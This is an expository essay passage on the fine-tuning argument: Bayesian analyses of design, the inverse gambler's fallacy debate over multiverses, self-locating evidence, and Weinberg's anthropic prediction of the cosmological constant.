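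Barnes finds this ridiculous, but Nygaard shows that the theorem is harmless here. To make the story fit, Nygaard supposes that the shards are coated in a poison that would kill you at the slightest touch. If you are alive, you already know that every shard missed, and looking at the silhouettes gives you no further evidence. Your survival had already made ordinary paths extremely improbable, and it remains the reason to take your grandfather seriously. The theorem therefore does not affect the argument from the existence of life, so long as we are allowed to treat our existence as evidence.

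### The narrow range as new evidence

John Roberts and Roger White avoid the problem of old evidence by using as evidence the fact that the life-permitting ranges are narrow, rather than the existence of life. Everyone has always known that life exists, but physicists discovered only in the twentieth century that the ranges are narrow. Fumagalli also treats this as the relevant evidence. Our existence didn't guarantee the discovery, since physicists might have found that almost any constants would permit life. Fumagalli reports that even Sober accepted in 2019 that selection effects don't undermine this evidence.

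Roberts compares the discovery to finding a target. You see a dart in an unmarked wall, and you can't tell from its position whether anyone aimed it. Then you put on infrared goggles and see a target with the dart in its bullseye. You now have strong evidence that someone aimed the dart, although you already knew where it was.

Let X be the spot where the dart landed, and T the statement that X is a bullseye. By Bayes' theorem, the strength of this evidence is:

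P(T | aimed, X) / P(T | unaimed, X) = [P(aimed, X | T) / P(aimed, X)] ÷ [P(unaimed, X | T) / P(unaimed, X)]

Roberts needs two assumptions. The first is that someone is much more likely to have aimed a dart at X and hit it if X is a bullseye, which makes the first bracket large. The second is that an unaimed dart is about as likely to land on X whether or not X is a bullseye, which makes the second bracket about 1. The evidence therefore favours aiming.

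Neither assumption determines how probable it was that an unaimed dart would land on X. Unaimed darts might be spread evenly over the wall or nearly always land near the floor. Whatever its value, this probability appears in both the numerator and denominator of the second bracket, so it cancels. It corresponds to the prior over parameters, which causes most of the trouble with infinite ranges and changes of variable.

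The difficulty is now in estimating the first bracket, which depends on what a thrower might have aimed at. If the bullseye could have been at any of 10,000 spots, and a thrower who aims at it hits it half the time, the bracket is 0.5 ÷ (1/10,000), or 5,000. With a designer, we would have to estimate what it might have aimed at instead of life, and physics gives us no way to do that.

### Do narrow ranges count against a designer?

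The dart story also differs from our situation in that you didn't know there was a target until you put on the goggles, whereas we have always known that the constants permit life. It is as if we had always known that the dart was in a red area and only later discovered how small that area was.

Weisberg and White call laws "stringent" if only a few values of the constants permit life under them, and "lax" if many do. Weisberg argued in 2010 that discovering our laws are stringent adds nothing to the case for design. White replied in *What fine-tuning's got to do with it* (2011) that assumptions Weisberg had granted were enough to make the discovery relevant.

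An example with two walls, each with 10,000 squares, shows what they disagree about. The stringent wall has one red square, and the lax wall has 5,000. We know that a dart has landed on a red square, but we don't know which wall it hit.

| How the dart got there | Probability that it is on the stringent wall | Support over a random throw if we find it there |
|---|---|---|
| A random throw happened to hit red | 1/5,001 | – |
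| A thrower who wanted red picked a wall, then a red square on it | 1/2 | 2,500 to 1 |
| A thrower who wanted red picked from all 5,001 red squares equally | 1/5,001 | None |

White's argument applies to a thrower who picks a wall first. Finding the dart on the stringent wall would be very surprising if the throw was random, but not if that thrower chose the wall. Weisberg's argument applies to a thrower who picks from all the red squares. That thrower nearly always hits the lax wall, as do random throws that hit red, so finding the dart on the stringent wall is no evidence about whether the throw was random.

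White's reasoning depends on the premise that stringent laws, before we take life into account, are not evidence against a designer. Weisberg attacked this premise in 2012. Defenders of design believe that a designer makes life probable and that stringent laws make it improbable. Someone who learned that the laws were stringent but knew nothing of life should therefore become less confident in a designer, provided that no life-permitting universe is more probable than any other. In the dart example, learning only that the dart is on the stringent wall counts 2,500 to 1 against the thrower who picks from all the red squares, because that thrower would hardly ever use that wall. A defender can reply that a designer might choose the laws first and then adjust the constants to suit them. Weisberg anticipated this reply, but we have too little evidence about designers of universes to know in what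 order they would choose.

*Weisberg on design* (2012) defends a different role for fine-tuning, in which the existence of life supports design, but only if the universe is fine-tuned. On the lax wall, a red hit favours a thrower who wanted red over a random throw by only 2 to 1, but on the stringent wall it does so by 10,000 to 1. These ratios take the wall as given. If the choice of the stringent wall also counts as evidence, it counts 2,500 to 1 against a thrower who picks from all the red squares, which leaves only 4 to 1 in that thrower's favour. For a thrower who picks a wall first, the ratio stays at 10,000 to 1.

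Dorst and Dorst (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Divine Indifference*, think both kinds of designer are plausible. They compare White's designer to a novelist who has decided that the hero will overcome a challenge. That decision gives us no reason to expect an easy challenge, because the novelist can make the hero succeed anyway. Similarly, a designer who can adjust the constants doesn't need laws that allow life for many values of the constants. But since we know nothing else about the designer's preferences, it also seems reasonable to treat every life-permitting universe as equally likely, as Weisberg does.

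Dorst and Dorst propose dividing our confidence between the two views and averaging the results. They arrange possible laws from stringent to lax, with every degree equally common, and let the share of life-permitting settings rise steadily from almost none to almost all. They place our universe where only one setting in 10⁵³ permits life. Given that life exists, our laws are then about 5 × 10⁵² times as probable under White's kind of designer as under chance. Even someone who gives White's view a probability of only one in a million should therefore multiply the odds on design by at least 5 × 10⁴⁶. To avoid any increase, they say, you would have to think White less likely to be right than a fair coin is to land heads 175 times in a row.

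The size of this effect depends on the figure of 10⁵³, which in turn depends on the prior over parameters. With the log-uniform priors that gave five constants a combined probability of one in 90,000, the same model guarantees an increase in the odds on design only for people who give White's view a probability above one in 45,000. That is still a modest requirement, and someone who gives it 1 percent should multiply the odds on design by at least 450.

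The argument depends more on the assumption that every degree of stringency is equally common. This assumption implies that half of all the universes in the model permit life, so anyone who knows only that life exists should find stringent laws very surprising. But if nearly all possible laws are stringent, as the alternatives that Barnes lists suggest, we should expect narrow ranges whether or not there is a designer, just as we would expect to find the dart on a stringent wall if there were hardly any lax ones. Discovering that the ranges are narrow would then add little to the case against chance, which would again depend on counting our own existence as evidence.

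## Is fine-tuning evidence for many universes?

A multiverse might explain why our universe's constants permit life. If there are enough universes with different constants, at least one will probably permit life, and observers will find themselves in one that does. Critics reply that we have seen only one universe, and that the existence of others would not make this one more likely to permit life.

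### The basic argument

Let p be the probability that a single universe permits life. Suppose there are N universes and that their constants are independent, so that the constants of one tell us nothing about those of another. The probability that they all rule out life is (1 − p)^N, so:

P(at least one permits life) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The table uses the two combined probabilities for five constants, 1 in 90,000 with log-uniform priors and 10⁻¹³⁶ with the priors Barnes prefers.

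| Number of universes | If p = 1/90,000 | If p = 10⁻¹³⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 percent | 10⁻¹³⁶ |
| 1,000 | 1.1 percent | 10⁻¹³³ |
| 90,000 | 63 percent | 9 × 10⁻¹³² |
| 10¹³⁶ | almost 1 | 63 percent |
| 10¹⁴⁰ | almost 1 | almost 1 |

Dividing by p, the probability for a single universe, gives the likelihood ratio in favour of the multiverse:

[1 − (1 − p)^N] / p

This factor is close to N while N is much smaller than 1/p, and it never exceeds 1/p. With the log-uniform priors, even infinitely many universes can't raise the odds of a multiverse by a factor of more than 90,000. Someone who began with odds of a million to 1 against a multiverse would still favour a single universe by about 11 to 1. With Barnes's priors, the same person could end up favouring the multiverse by as much as 10¹³⁰ to 1. The argument for a multiverse therefore depends on the prior over parameters. It also needs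 the constants to differ between universes, because extra universes with the same constants would make no difference.

### The inverse gambler's fallacy

The philosopher Ian Hacking objected in 1987 that this reasoning resembles a mistake about dice. A gambler is about to bet on how many times a pair of dice has been rolled that evening, and asks to see the next roll first. It comes up double six, so he concludes that there have probably been many rolls. The probability of a double six on this roll is 1/36, whether it is the first of the evening or the thousandth. Hacking called this the inverse gambler's fallacy, after the ordinary gambler's fallacy, in which a player who has waited all night for a double six thinks that one is due.

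The gambler's mistake is easy to miss because a similar inference is sound. Suppose there was either 1 roll or 100, and a friend tells you only that there was at least one double six. The probability of this was 94 percent with 100 rolls and 2.8 percent with one, so it favours 100 rolls by 34 to 1. The gambler knows something more specific, that this particular roll was a double six, and the probability of that was 1/36 however many rolls there were.

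Hacking's target was John Wheeler's theory of an oscillating universe, which expands and collapses over and over. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he applied the charge only to universes that follow one another in time. Roger White extended it in 2000 to every kind of multiverse. He called our universe α and pointed out that if each universe gets its constants at random and independently, the number of other universes makes no difference to α. The two ways of stating the evidence then give different likelihood ratios:

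- If the evidence is that some universe permits life, the ratio is [1 − (1 − p)^N] / p.
- If the evidence is that α permits life, the ratio is p / p = 1.

We know that some universe permits life and, more specifically, that ours does. White holds that we can't set aside the more specific fact. Someone might suggest that I feel sick this morning because Adam got drunk last night. A report that somebody somewhere feels sick might be slight evidence that Adam did, but it stops being evidence once I know that the sick person is me. White's argument relies on the requirement of total evidence, the rule that we should judge hypotheses by everything we know.

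### McGrath's gambler and White's sleeper

P. J. McGrath replied to Hacking in 1988 that the gambler could have seen any roll, whereas we could not have seen a universe that rules out life. We are more like someone whose host calls them into the casino only if a double six comes up. This person learns from the call that there has been a double six, which is 34 times as likely if there were 100 rolls as if there was 1.

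The astronomer Martin Rees made a similar point by comparing the multiverse to a clothes shop. If the stock is large, a customer isn't surprised to find a suit that fits. White's answer applies to both comparisons. The customer looks through the stock, and McGrath's gambler waits outside for a call, but we were not "disembodied spirits waiting for a big bang" to make a universe that suited us. The mathematical physicist Klaas Landsman agrees that the inference to many universes works only with an extra metaphysical hypothesis, which he considers unwarranted.

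White's own comparison involves a group of sleepers, each with a partner who will roll two dice once. An organiser wakes each sleeper only if their partner rolls a double six. If you wake up, you learn nothing about how many other sleepers there are, because your chance of waking was 1/36 however many there were.

Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, argues that the difference between these cases is how the observer comes to see the roll, not how specific the evidence is. In his example, an urn is equally likely to hold one ball or two, and each ball is equally likely to be large or small. A small ball comes out. If the urn has a hole that only small balls fit through, the probability of this was 1/2 with one ball and 3/4 with two, so the observation favours two balls by 3 to 2. If the hole lets out a ball at random, whatever its size, the probability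 was 1/2 in both cases, so the observation favours neither.

The table applies the same test to the dice, with either one roll or a million. In the last case, which is Bradley's, each of a million people is assigned a possible roll, and the organiser brings to the laboratory only the people whose rolls will take place.

| When the observer sees a double six | Probability with 1 roll | Probability with a million | Support for a million |
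|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking: the observer sees whichever roll comes next | 1/36 | 1/36 | None |
| McGrath: the organiser wakes the observer if any roll is a double six | 1/36 | Almost 1 | 36 to 1 |
| White: the organiser wakes the observer if their partner rolls a double six | 1/36 | 1/36 | None |
| Bradley: as in White's case, but the partner may never roll | 1 in 36 million | 1/36 | A million to 1 |

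White's case fits our situation only if we could not have existed in any universe but α. He points out that even a perfect copy of our universe would contain other people who resembled us. Bradley accepts this, but thinks that whatever determines our identity could also have occurred in another universe. If so, each additional universe is another chance for us to exist.

Bradley thinks that if he is wrong about this and we could exist only in α, the last row of the table describes us. A larger number of universes makes it more likely that α is among them, so our existence would favour a multiverse even more strongly. But he acknowledges that the support would then come from α's existence, not from its having the right constants. The support would be just as strong if every universe permitted life, so although this may be an argument for many universes, it doesn't depend on fine-tuning.

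### What makes this universe this one?

White's calculation assumes that "this universe" refers to a definite universe before we know whether it permits life. Neil Manson and Michael Thrush questioned this in 2003. They thought White's objection takes for granted that we couldn't have existed in another universe. Even if nobody could have had different parents, your parents, and theirs, might have lived in a different universe.

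Manson and Thrush also argued that the objection is no better than a similar one about planets. The existence of many planets helps explain why we live on a habitable one, and nobody objects that the other planets did nothing to make the Earth habitable.

This comparison is persuasive, but it concerns explanation more than evidence. Astronomers found other planets with telescopes and did not infer them from the Earth's good climate. Suppose people had known, before they could see any other planet, that only one planet in a million is habitable. It seems reasonable for them to have guessed that there were many planets, but we may be influenced by knowing that the guess would have been right.

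The philosopher Philip Goff defends White's side in *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?* (2024) and, for general readers, in Scientific American's *Our Improbable Existence Is No Evidence for a Multiverse*. Critics had complained that White simply assumes our universe could have had other constants. Goff answers by considering the kind of multiverse that physicists discuss most, in which new universes keep forming as space inflates, and string theory allows each to have different constants. If a random process gave our universe its constants after it had begun to form, the same universe could have ended up with different ones. This counts against Bradley's suggestion that a universe is α because of its properties, but it leaves open whether α would have existed if there were only one universe.

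Seward (2013), in *Fine-tuning as Evidence for a Multiverse*, argues that White's reasoning applies, if at all, only to multiverses with particular features. His reasoning may not apply to a single universe whose constants vary from region to region, which the Stanford Encyclopedia counts as a kind of multiverse in this debate. The more regions there are, the more likely this universe is to permit life somewhere. White could restate his objection in terms of our region, but it would be odd if the strength of the evidence depended on whether we called distant places regions or universes.

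### Must we use all our evidence?

Most replies to White accept the requirement of total evidence and dispute what it implies. Epstein uses one of White's examples to reject the requirement itself in *The Fine-Tuning Argument and the Requirement of Total Evidence* (2016). An organiser will wake Jane if any player rolls a double six. She wakes and infers that there were probably many players. White accepts this inference because he thinks Jane knows only that somebody rolled a double six. But Epstein points out that she can call the player whose roll woke her Asha, and then she also knows that Asha rolled a double six. The probability of this was 1/36 however many players there were. If Jane had to use her most specific evidence, she would lose a good inference just by inventing a name.

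He gives a similar example about fish. You don't know whether the fish in a lake are mostly large or mostly small, and you catch a large one, which you name Asha. You were no more likely to catch Asha in one kind of lake than in the other, so describing the catch as "Asha" instead of "a large fish" seems to make it worthless as evidence about the lake.

Epstein's remedy, taken from experimental practice, is to describe a result only in terms that were available before it occurred, because otherwise we would describe each possible result differently. Nobody could have picked out Asha before the catch, or α, you or me before there were universes. Epstein concludes that we should describe our evidence as "someone observes a life-permitting universe", which favours a multiverse. White's sleeper is different because she knew who she was before she fell asleep. Epstein also turns White's remark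 about spirits against him, since we weren't spirits watching α and hoping that it in particular would suit us, either.

Paul Draper defended the requirement of total evidence in 2020, as did Martin Barrett and Elliott Sober. Draper argued that on a natural reading of the requirement, Epstein's examples are not real exceptions to it. The fish example supports him. If 90 percent of the fish are large in one kind of lake and 10 percent in the other, any particular fish, including Asha, is nine times as likely to be large in the first. Your total evidence, that you caught Asha and that Asha is large, therefore favours the first kind of lake by 9 to 1. The support disappears only if you treat Asha's size as something you knew all along.

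Jane's case is similar. There are either 100 players, wearing shirts numbered 1 to 100, or just one, whose number is chosen at random from the same range. Jane wakes, and the organiser names a player who rolled a double six, choosing at random if there were several. The player is number 57. The probability of this is 0.94/100, or 0.0094, with 100 players, and 1/100 × 1/36, or 0.00028, with one, so the ratio is again 34 to 1. Jane can use her most specific evidence and still infer that there were many players, because with only one, number 57 would probably not have been playing.

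Epstein's rule also has a problem, because before any universes existed, nobody could have picked out life as the interesting property, and nobody could have picked out α either. He needs another reason for allowing the description that mentions life and not the one that mentions α.

Keeping only the general evidence would in any case make ordinary experiences strong evidence for many universes. *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* (Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell 2022) shows this with an example from Jorge Luis Borges, who imagined a library of every possible 410-page book, most of them gibberish. Suppose you read one of these books, and count as evidence only that somebody, somewhere, reads a book with exactly that text. This is about 10¹⁰⁰ times as probable if there are 10¹⁰⁰ universes as if there is one. It would raise the probability of such a multiverse from one in a million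 to 0.999…, with 94 nines. Hearing music or eating a sandwich would have a similar effect if the experience were described in enough detail. We can avoid this conclusion only if it matters that you, and not just somebody, read the book.

### Rules for reasoning about yourself

Self-locating evidence is evidence about which person you are or where you are. Philosophers have not agreed on how to handle it, but Isaacs and colleagues compare three leading rules. All three start from prior probabilities for the ways the world might be and rule out observers whose situation differs from yours.

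- Self-Sampling: reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who exist. Each possible world's probability is divided equally among its observers before you rule any of them out.
- Self-Indication: give each possible world extra weight in proportion to the number of observers in it who are in your situation.
- Compartmentalized Conditionalization: treat "I see a black room" as if you had learned only that someone sees a black room.

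Isaacs and colleagues test the rules on a simple model. There is either one universe or four. Each universe is a room in one of four equally likely colours, and you find yourself in a black room. They do the calculation first with an observer in every room, then with a 1/10 chance that any given room has one. The table shows how strongly being in a black room favours four universes over one.

| Rule | Every universe has an observer | One in ten has an observer | Formula |
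|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Sampling | 1 (no support) | 3.4 | [1 − (1 − p)^N] / p |
| Self-Indication | 4 | 4 | N |
| Compartmentalized Conditionalization | 2.7 | 3.85 | [1 − (1 − pq)^N] / pq |

Here p is the probability that a universe has an observer, and q is the probability that an observer sees a black room. All three rules favour the multiverse when life is improbable, but they differ on whether its improbability matters. Under Self-Indication it doesn't, because a smaller p reduces the expected number of observers in the same proportion for one universe and for four, so the ratio stays at 4. White noticed this and objected that an argument that would work just as well without fine-tuning can't be the argument from fine-tuning. He was right about that, but wrong to add that greater fine-tuning would weaken the argument.

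Each rule has unwelcome consequences. Self-Indication favours larger worlds whatever we observe. Compartmentalized Conditionalization makes Borges's books evidence for a multiverse, and it also fails in simpler cases. Suppose a coin toss decides whether one or two of three people see a red light and the rest see green. If you are one of the three and see red, this should favour two people seeing red over one by 2 to 1. But someone sees red in either case, so the rule leaves the odds even.

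Self-Sampling leads to the doomsday argument. Suppose a device has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying humanity in 2200, and that otherwise people will spread through space for a billion years. If humanity survives, someone living now is in a tiny minority of all the people who ever live, so Self-Sampling makes it almost certain that the device will go off. Self-Sampling also requires us to decide who counts as an observer, such as whether to include ants or supercomputers.

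All three rules give equal probability to observers in the same world who have the same evidence. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* that this raises a sceptical worry about Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form by random fluctuation with false memories of a life. If a world contains many more of these than ordinary people with the same experiences, then under these rules you should conclude that you are probably a Boltzmann brain. Rules that favour ordinary people avoid this conclusion, but they create puzzles about when to trust known chances.

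### A result that covers many rules

Every known rule has problems, but Isaacs and colleagues prove that even a correct rule we haven't yet found would be hard to reconcile with White's view. A small example shows the idea of the proof. A coin toss decides whether there is one universe or two, and each universe has a 1/10 chance of containing an observer. The universes are labelled "Universe One" and "Universe Two" on the outside, where nobody inside can see. If there is only one universe, it is Universe One.

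| Outcome | Prior probability |
|---|---|
| One universe, with an observer | 0.05 |
| One universe, empty | 0.45 |
| Two universes, with an observer only in Universe One | 0.045 |
| Two universes, with an observer only in Universe Two | 0.045 |
| Two universes, with an observer in each | 0.005 |
| Two universes, both empty | 0.405 |

If you learn only that some universe has an observer, the odds on two universes become 0.095 to 0.05, or 1.9 to 1. If you learn that Universe One has an observer, they are 0.05 to 0.05, and you have learned nothing about the number of universes. The difference comes entirely from the fourth row, where only Universe Two has an observer. That observer would also say "this universe", and you can't tell whether yours is Universe One or Universe Two. So even if you are in fact in Universe One, which had only a 1/10 chance of containing life, it doesn't follow that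 you should reason as if you had learned that Universe One has an observer.

Now suppose we don't know the right rule. Among the outcomes in which exactly one universe has an observer, the prior odds are 0.09 to 0.05, or 1.8 to 1, in favour of two universes. Nothing the observer sees can change these odds, because the observer's surroundings are the same whether or not there is an empty universe elsewhere. Your existence eliminates the outcomes with no observers, which leaves the one-universe hypothesis with only the outcome in the first row. The two-universe hypothesis has 1.8 times as much probability, plus whatever the rule gives to the outcome with two observers. So your existence favours two universes by at least 1.8 to 1, whichever rule is correct.

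Under the general theorem, a multiverse of N universes gains support over a single universe whenever N is less than 1/p. This covers up to 89,999 universes if p is 1 in 90,000, and nearly 10¹³⁶ if p is 10⁻¹³⁶. A second theorem covers any finite number and gives a ratio of at least [1 − (1 − p)^N] / p, the same as in the basic argument. It also assumes that our evidence would not favour a single universe if every universe were certain to contain observers. Isaacs and colleagues don't regard this as obvious. Under Self-Sampling, for example, the assumption fails if our universe has surprisingly few inhabitants for an inhabited universe.

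The first theorem rests on four assumptions:

1. Each universe gets its features independently, with the same probabilities however many universes there are.
2. An observer's evidence depends only on what is in their own universe.
3. The evidence doesn't change the relative probability of two worlds whose inhabited universes match in everything relevant to their observers' evidence. Empty universes make no difference.
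4. Observers can be certain that there is at least one observer.

### Where a critic could resist

Goff's point that our universe could have had other constants is consistent with all of these assumptions. In the example, each universe could have been empty, and the result still favours two universes. To defend White's conclusion, a critic could reject the third assumption and weight each outcome by the share of its universes that contain observers. The outcomes with one observer in two universes would then count for half, and the total for two universes would be 0.045 + 0.005 = 0.05, the same as for one.

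This rule works for any number of universes, because on average the share that contain observers is p. But it treats us as if we had been assigned to a universe at random and then found out whether it was habitable. Under the rule, a distant empty universe would also count against a hypothesis, even though it would not affect anything we could see. White's rejection of disembodied spirits fits badly with the rule. A critic who thinks that each of us belongs to one particular universe could defend the rule, but would also have to explain why that universe was certain to exist even if there was only one.

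The first assumption is easier to reject because it is an idealisation. In an actual physical theory, universes might share a common origin and have related constants. Hypotheses about a designer also violate the assumption, and can reverse the result. Kenneth Boyce and Philip Swenson argued in 2024 that if White's objection succeeds, the fine-tuning of this universe is evidence against a multiverse. For example, suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a designer who makes sure that exactly one universe permits life, and that chance alone would almost never produce such a universe. If there is only one universe, the probability that it permits life is about 1 percent. If there are 1,000, the probability that this one does is about 1 in 100,000. The evidence that this universe permits life then favours a single universe by 1,000 to 1, although the evidence that at least one universe permits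 life favours neither hypothesis.

Another way to resist is to deny that self-locating probabilities have correct values. *Against Self-Location* (2024) separates two kinds of uncertainty. If you wake up and wonder what time it is, you are really uncertain about what the world is like, because you woke at only one time. If you know everything about a multiverse except which of its universes is yours, you are uncertain only about yourself. The paper argues that reason doesn't compel us to assign any particular probabilities in cases of the second kind. That would undermine the three rules, which divide probability among observers in the same world. It has less force against the proof in the small example, which relies on comparing worlds with a single observer each.

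Bradford Saad also argued in 2024 that discovering fine-tuning should make us more confident that other universes exist. His reply to White distinguishes the support evidence gives to an ideal reasoner from the support it gives to people like us. The Stanford Encyclopedia also lists Quentin Ruyant (2025) among the defenders of the inference from fine-tuning to a multiverse. Cory Juhl had reached a similar conclusion in *Finetuning, many worlds, and the 'inverse gambler's fallacy'* (2005), accepting that Hacking had identified a real fallacy but denying that arguments for many universes commit it.

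Simon Friederich suspects that the question may have no determinate answer. He argues that our situation differs too much from the casino cases, or any other case where people agree on the right answer, for the usual standards of rationality to settle it. The casino examples give this some support, since each one assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether we could have been somewhere else. The theorem doesn't depend on such analogies, so if Friederich is right, at least one of its assumptions must be neither clearly correct nor clearly mistaken when applied to our own existence. The third assumption is the most likely candidate, because in ordinary life we never have to decide whether people who might not have existed should take account of places where nobody exists.

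## Can a multiverse theory supply the missing probabilities?

The argument from fine-tuning to many universes needs a value for p, the probability that a single universe permits life, and every value so far has come from a chosen prior. A physical theory of the multiverse might make that choice unnecessary. If some process keeps producing universes with different constants, the process determines how often each value occurs, and we could calculate those frequencies instead of assuming them. Such a theory might also have independent evidence, in which case the case for other universes would no longer depend on whether the inference from fine-tuning commits the inverse gambler's fallacy. Physicists have pursued this approach furthest for the cosmological constant.

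### Bubbles and the landscape

The best-known proposal combines inflation with string theory. In most models of inflation, the rapid expansion ends in some regions, which become universes like ours, but always continues in the space between them, producing more universes. This is called eternal inflation, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most models of it lead to infinitely many universes.

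String theory seems to permit 10⁵⁰⁰ or more different sets of constants, which physicists call the landscape. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, explains how space could pass from one set to another. Quantum tunnelling, the process that lets a helium nucleus escape from a uranium atom, occasionally creates a bubble of space with different constants, which then expands into its surroundings. Given unlimited time, even very improbable bubbles should form somewhere.

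Independent evidence supports only part of this picture. Inflation correctly predicted the pattern of slight variations in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, although some prominent cosmologists still reject the theory. No experiment has confirmed string theory, and Janssen acknowledges that it does not rigorously imply the multiverse. A collision with another bubble might have left a mark on the microwave background, but searches have found no clear sign of one.

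No one has worked out how often each set of constants would occur. According to *Solutions to the cosmological constant problems*, the multiverse explanation of the cosmological constant is incomplete without a particle theory that lets the constant vary and a theory of initial conditions that gives the prior probabilities of its values. Steven Weinberg found a way to make a prediction without most of this information.

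### Weinberg's argument

In 1987, when most physicists believed that the cosmological constant was exactly zero, Weinberg asked how large it could be without preventing galaxies from forming. Matter thins out as space expands, but the energy density of empty space stays the same and eventually dominates. A region that starts out slightly denser than average becomes a galaxy only if its own gravity stops its expansion before that happens. For a spherical region, the condition is:

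δ ≥ (729 ρᵥ / 500 ρ)^(1/3)

Here δ is the region's excess density as a fraction of the average, ρ is the average density of matter when the microwave background formed, and ρᵥ is the energy density of empty space. Because of the cube root, a region with twice the excess can still collapse when ρᵥ is eight times as large.

Weinberg suggested that the constant was probably not far below the largest value that would let the earliest galaxies form. Astronomers later saw galaxies from a time when matter was at least 125 times as dense as it is now, so galaxies must be able to form with a constant of that size. But observations had already ruled out a constant that large in our universe, as Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg acknowledged in *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant* (1998). They replaced the largest permitted value with the value a typical observer would measure. Most observers live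 in typical galaxies, which formed later than the earliest ones and tolerate only a smaller constant.

To find what observers would measure, they multiplied the prior by the number of observers:

P_obs(ρᵥ) = A(ρᵥ) P(ρᵥ) / ∫ A(ρᵥ) P(ρᵥ) dρᵥ

P(ρᵥ) is the prior, which in a multiverse describes how often each value occurs. A(ρᵥ) is the average number of astronomers who measure the constant in a universe with that value. The integral in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

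### A flat prior over a narrow window

Weinberg and his co-authors assumed a flat (uniform) prior, but only within the window where galaxies can form. Even 100,000 times the measured cosmological constant is only about 10⁻¹¹⁸ of the Planck density, so any prior that varies smoothly over the much larger scales of particle physics will hardly change across that window.

The exception would be a prior with a peak or a gap at zero. Martel and colleagues know of nothing in fundamental physics that makes a cosmological constant of zero special. They compare the prior to a probability distribution for the temperature of Antarctic ice. That distribution has to fall to zero at absolute zero and at the melting point, which are physical limits, but nobody expects anything special at zero degrees Fahrenheit.

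Assuming that the prior is flat inside the life-permitting window is much weaker than assuming a uniform prior over the whole range up to the Planck density. Suppose one prior is a bell curve as wide as the Planck density, and another is a bell curve 10⁶⁰ times narrower. A life-permitting cosmological constant is 10⁶⁰ times as probable under the narrower prior. But both priors are flat inside the window, and their heights cancel in the formula for what observers will measure, so they give the same prediction.

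The formula therefore doesn't give the probability of a life-permitting constant, the number missing from the argument for many universes. It also assumes that the landscape has many values in the window. If 10⁵⁰⁰ values are spread evenly up to the Planck density, around 10³⁸⁰ of them lie below 10⁻¹²⁰ of that density. With only 10¹⁰⁰ values, there would probably be none.

Even with enough values, the prior might not be flat, because neighbouring values can belong to very different kinds of universe, which may form at very different rates. *The Cosmological Constant Problem, an Inspiration for New Physics* mentions that some physicists expect the prior to differ significantly from flat. Weinberg's reasoning makes a flat prior plausible, but confirming it would require calculating the rates at which these universes form.

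### How typical is our constant?

If every value of the constant up to 100 times ours allowed equally many observers, only 1 percent of those observers would measure a value as small as ours. The actual percentage depends on how quickly the number of observers falls as the constant increases.

Martel and colleagues assumed that the number of observers is proportional to the fraction of matter that ends up in galaxies. They found that 90 percent of observers would measure a cosmological constant between 0.02 and 3.7 times the average value. Astronomers already had hints of a positive constant. If observers need a galaxy about as massive as the bright part of the Milky Way, the values astronomers favoured were between 0.01 and 0.04 times the average, and between 3 and 9 percent of observers would measure a smaller value. If observers need enough matter for a small group of galaxies, between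 7 and 24 percent would.

The paper described this as encouraging, but said that a constant more than 100 times smaller than the average would count against the approach. In 1998, observations of exploding stars showed that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The density of dark energy was a little over twice that of matter, within the range the paper had considered. This was a success for the approach, which had predicted a nonzero constant, although the first estimate of its size had been too high.

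Later calculations model star formation in more detail. Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024), in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, calculated what fraction of ordinary matter would ever turn into stars if the constant were anywhere between zero and 100,000 times its measured value. The fraction is 23 percent in our universe and peaks at about 27 percent when the constant is a tenth of ours. At higher values it declines slowly, dropping below 5 percent only when the constant is more than 100 times ours.

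With a flat prior, this slow decline is bad for Weinberg's argument. The constant is a hundred times as likely to fall between 0 and 100 times our value as between 0 and 1 times it, so universes with large constants contribute most of the observers even though they make few stars. In the paper's calculation, half of all observers would measure a constant more than 539 times ours, and only 0.5 percent would measure one as small as ours. The paper compares these results with three other calculations, by Sudoh and colleagues (2017), a team including Barnes (2018), and Oh and colleagues (2022). All the results in the table use a flat prior and count observers per unit of matter.

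| Calculation | Median value measured by observers (ours = 1) | Observers who measure a value as small as ours |
|---|---|---|
| Martel and colleagues, 1998 | 3 to 43 | 3 to 24 percent |
| Sudoh and colleagues, 2017 | 9 to 12 | 7 to 10 percent |
| Team including Barnes, 2018 | 45 to 59 | 1.9 to 2.5 percent |
| Oh and colleagues, 2022 | 8 | 13 percent |
| Sorini and colleagues, 2024 | 539 | 0.5 percent |

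By Martel and colleagues' standard, the explanation would fail if the last result is right, since our constant is more than 500 times smaller than the median. But Sorini and colleagues do not explicitly include the jets from black holes that heat the gas in galaxies. These jets might suppress late star formation, which matters most in universes with a large constant, and so make our value less unusual. In all the calculations, our constant is smaller than most observers would measure, but how much smaller varies.

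Other priors can change the result greatly. If the energy density of empty space is the fourth power of a basic energy, we could put a uniform prior on that energy instead. The prior on the energy density is then proportional to ρᵥ^(−0.75), which favours small values, and the 0.5 percent becomes 39 percent. Sorini and colleagues see no compelling reason to choose this prior. The prior also makes zero a special value and excludes negative values, which are common in string theory.

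They also point out that the calculation is the same whether the other universes exist or are merely possible. If there is only one universe, and a flat prior describes our uncertainty about its constant, then given that it contains observers, we should expect them to measure roughly what Weinberg's formula predicts for the multiverse. Measuring a small constant therefore supports the flat prior and the assumption that observers need galaxies, but it doesn't by itself favour many universes over one. Martel and colleagues disagree because they think the reasoning is unjustified unless the other universes are real. They would be right if P(ρᵥ) could only be a frequency, but it could also be a reasonable degree of belief.

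### A universe that will collapse

A more recent calculation, Huang's (2026) *Falsifiable anthropic model from the string landscape*, changes the physics as well as the weights. String theory produces negative cosmological constants much more readily than positive ones. Huang supposes that ours is negative, and that an axion field, of a kind string theory also predicts, adds enough positive energy to make the expansion accelerate for now. In this model, the axion's energy eventually runs down and the universe then collapses.

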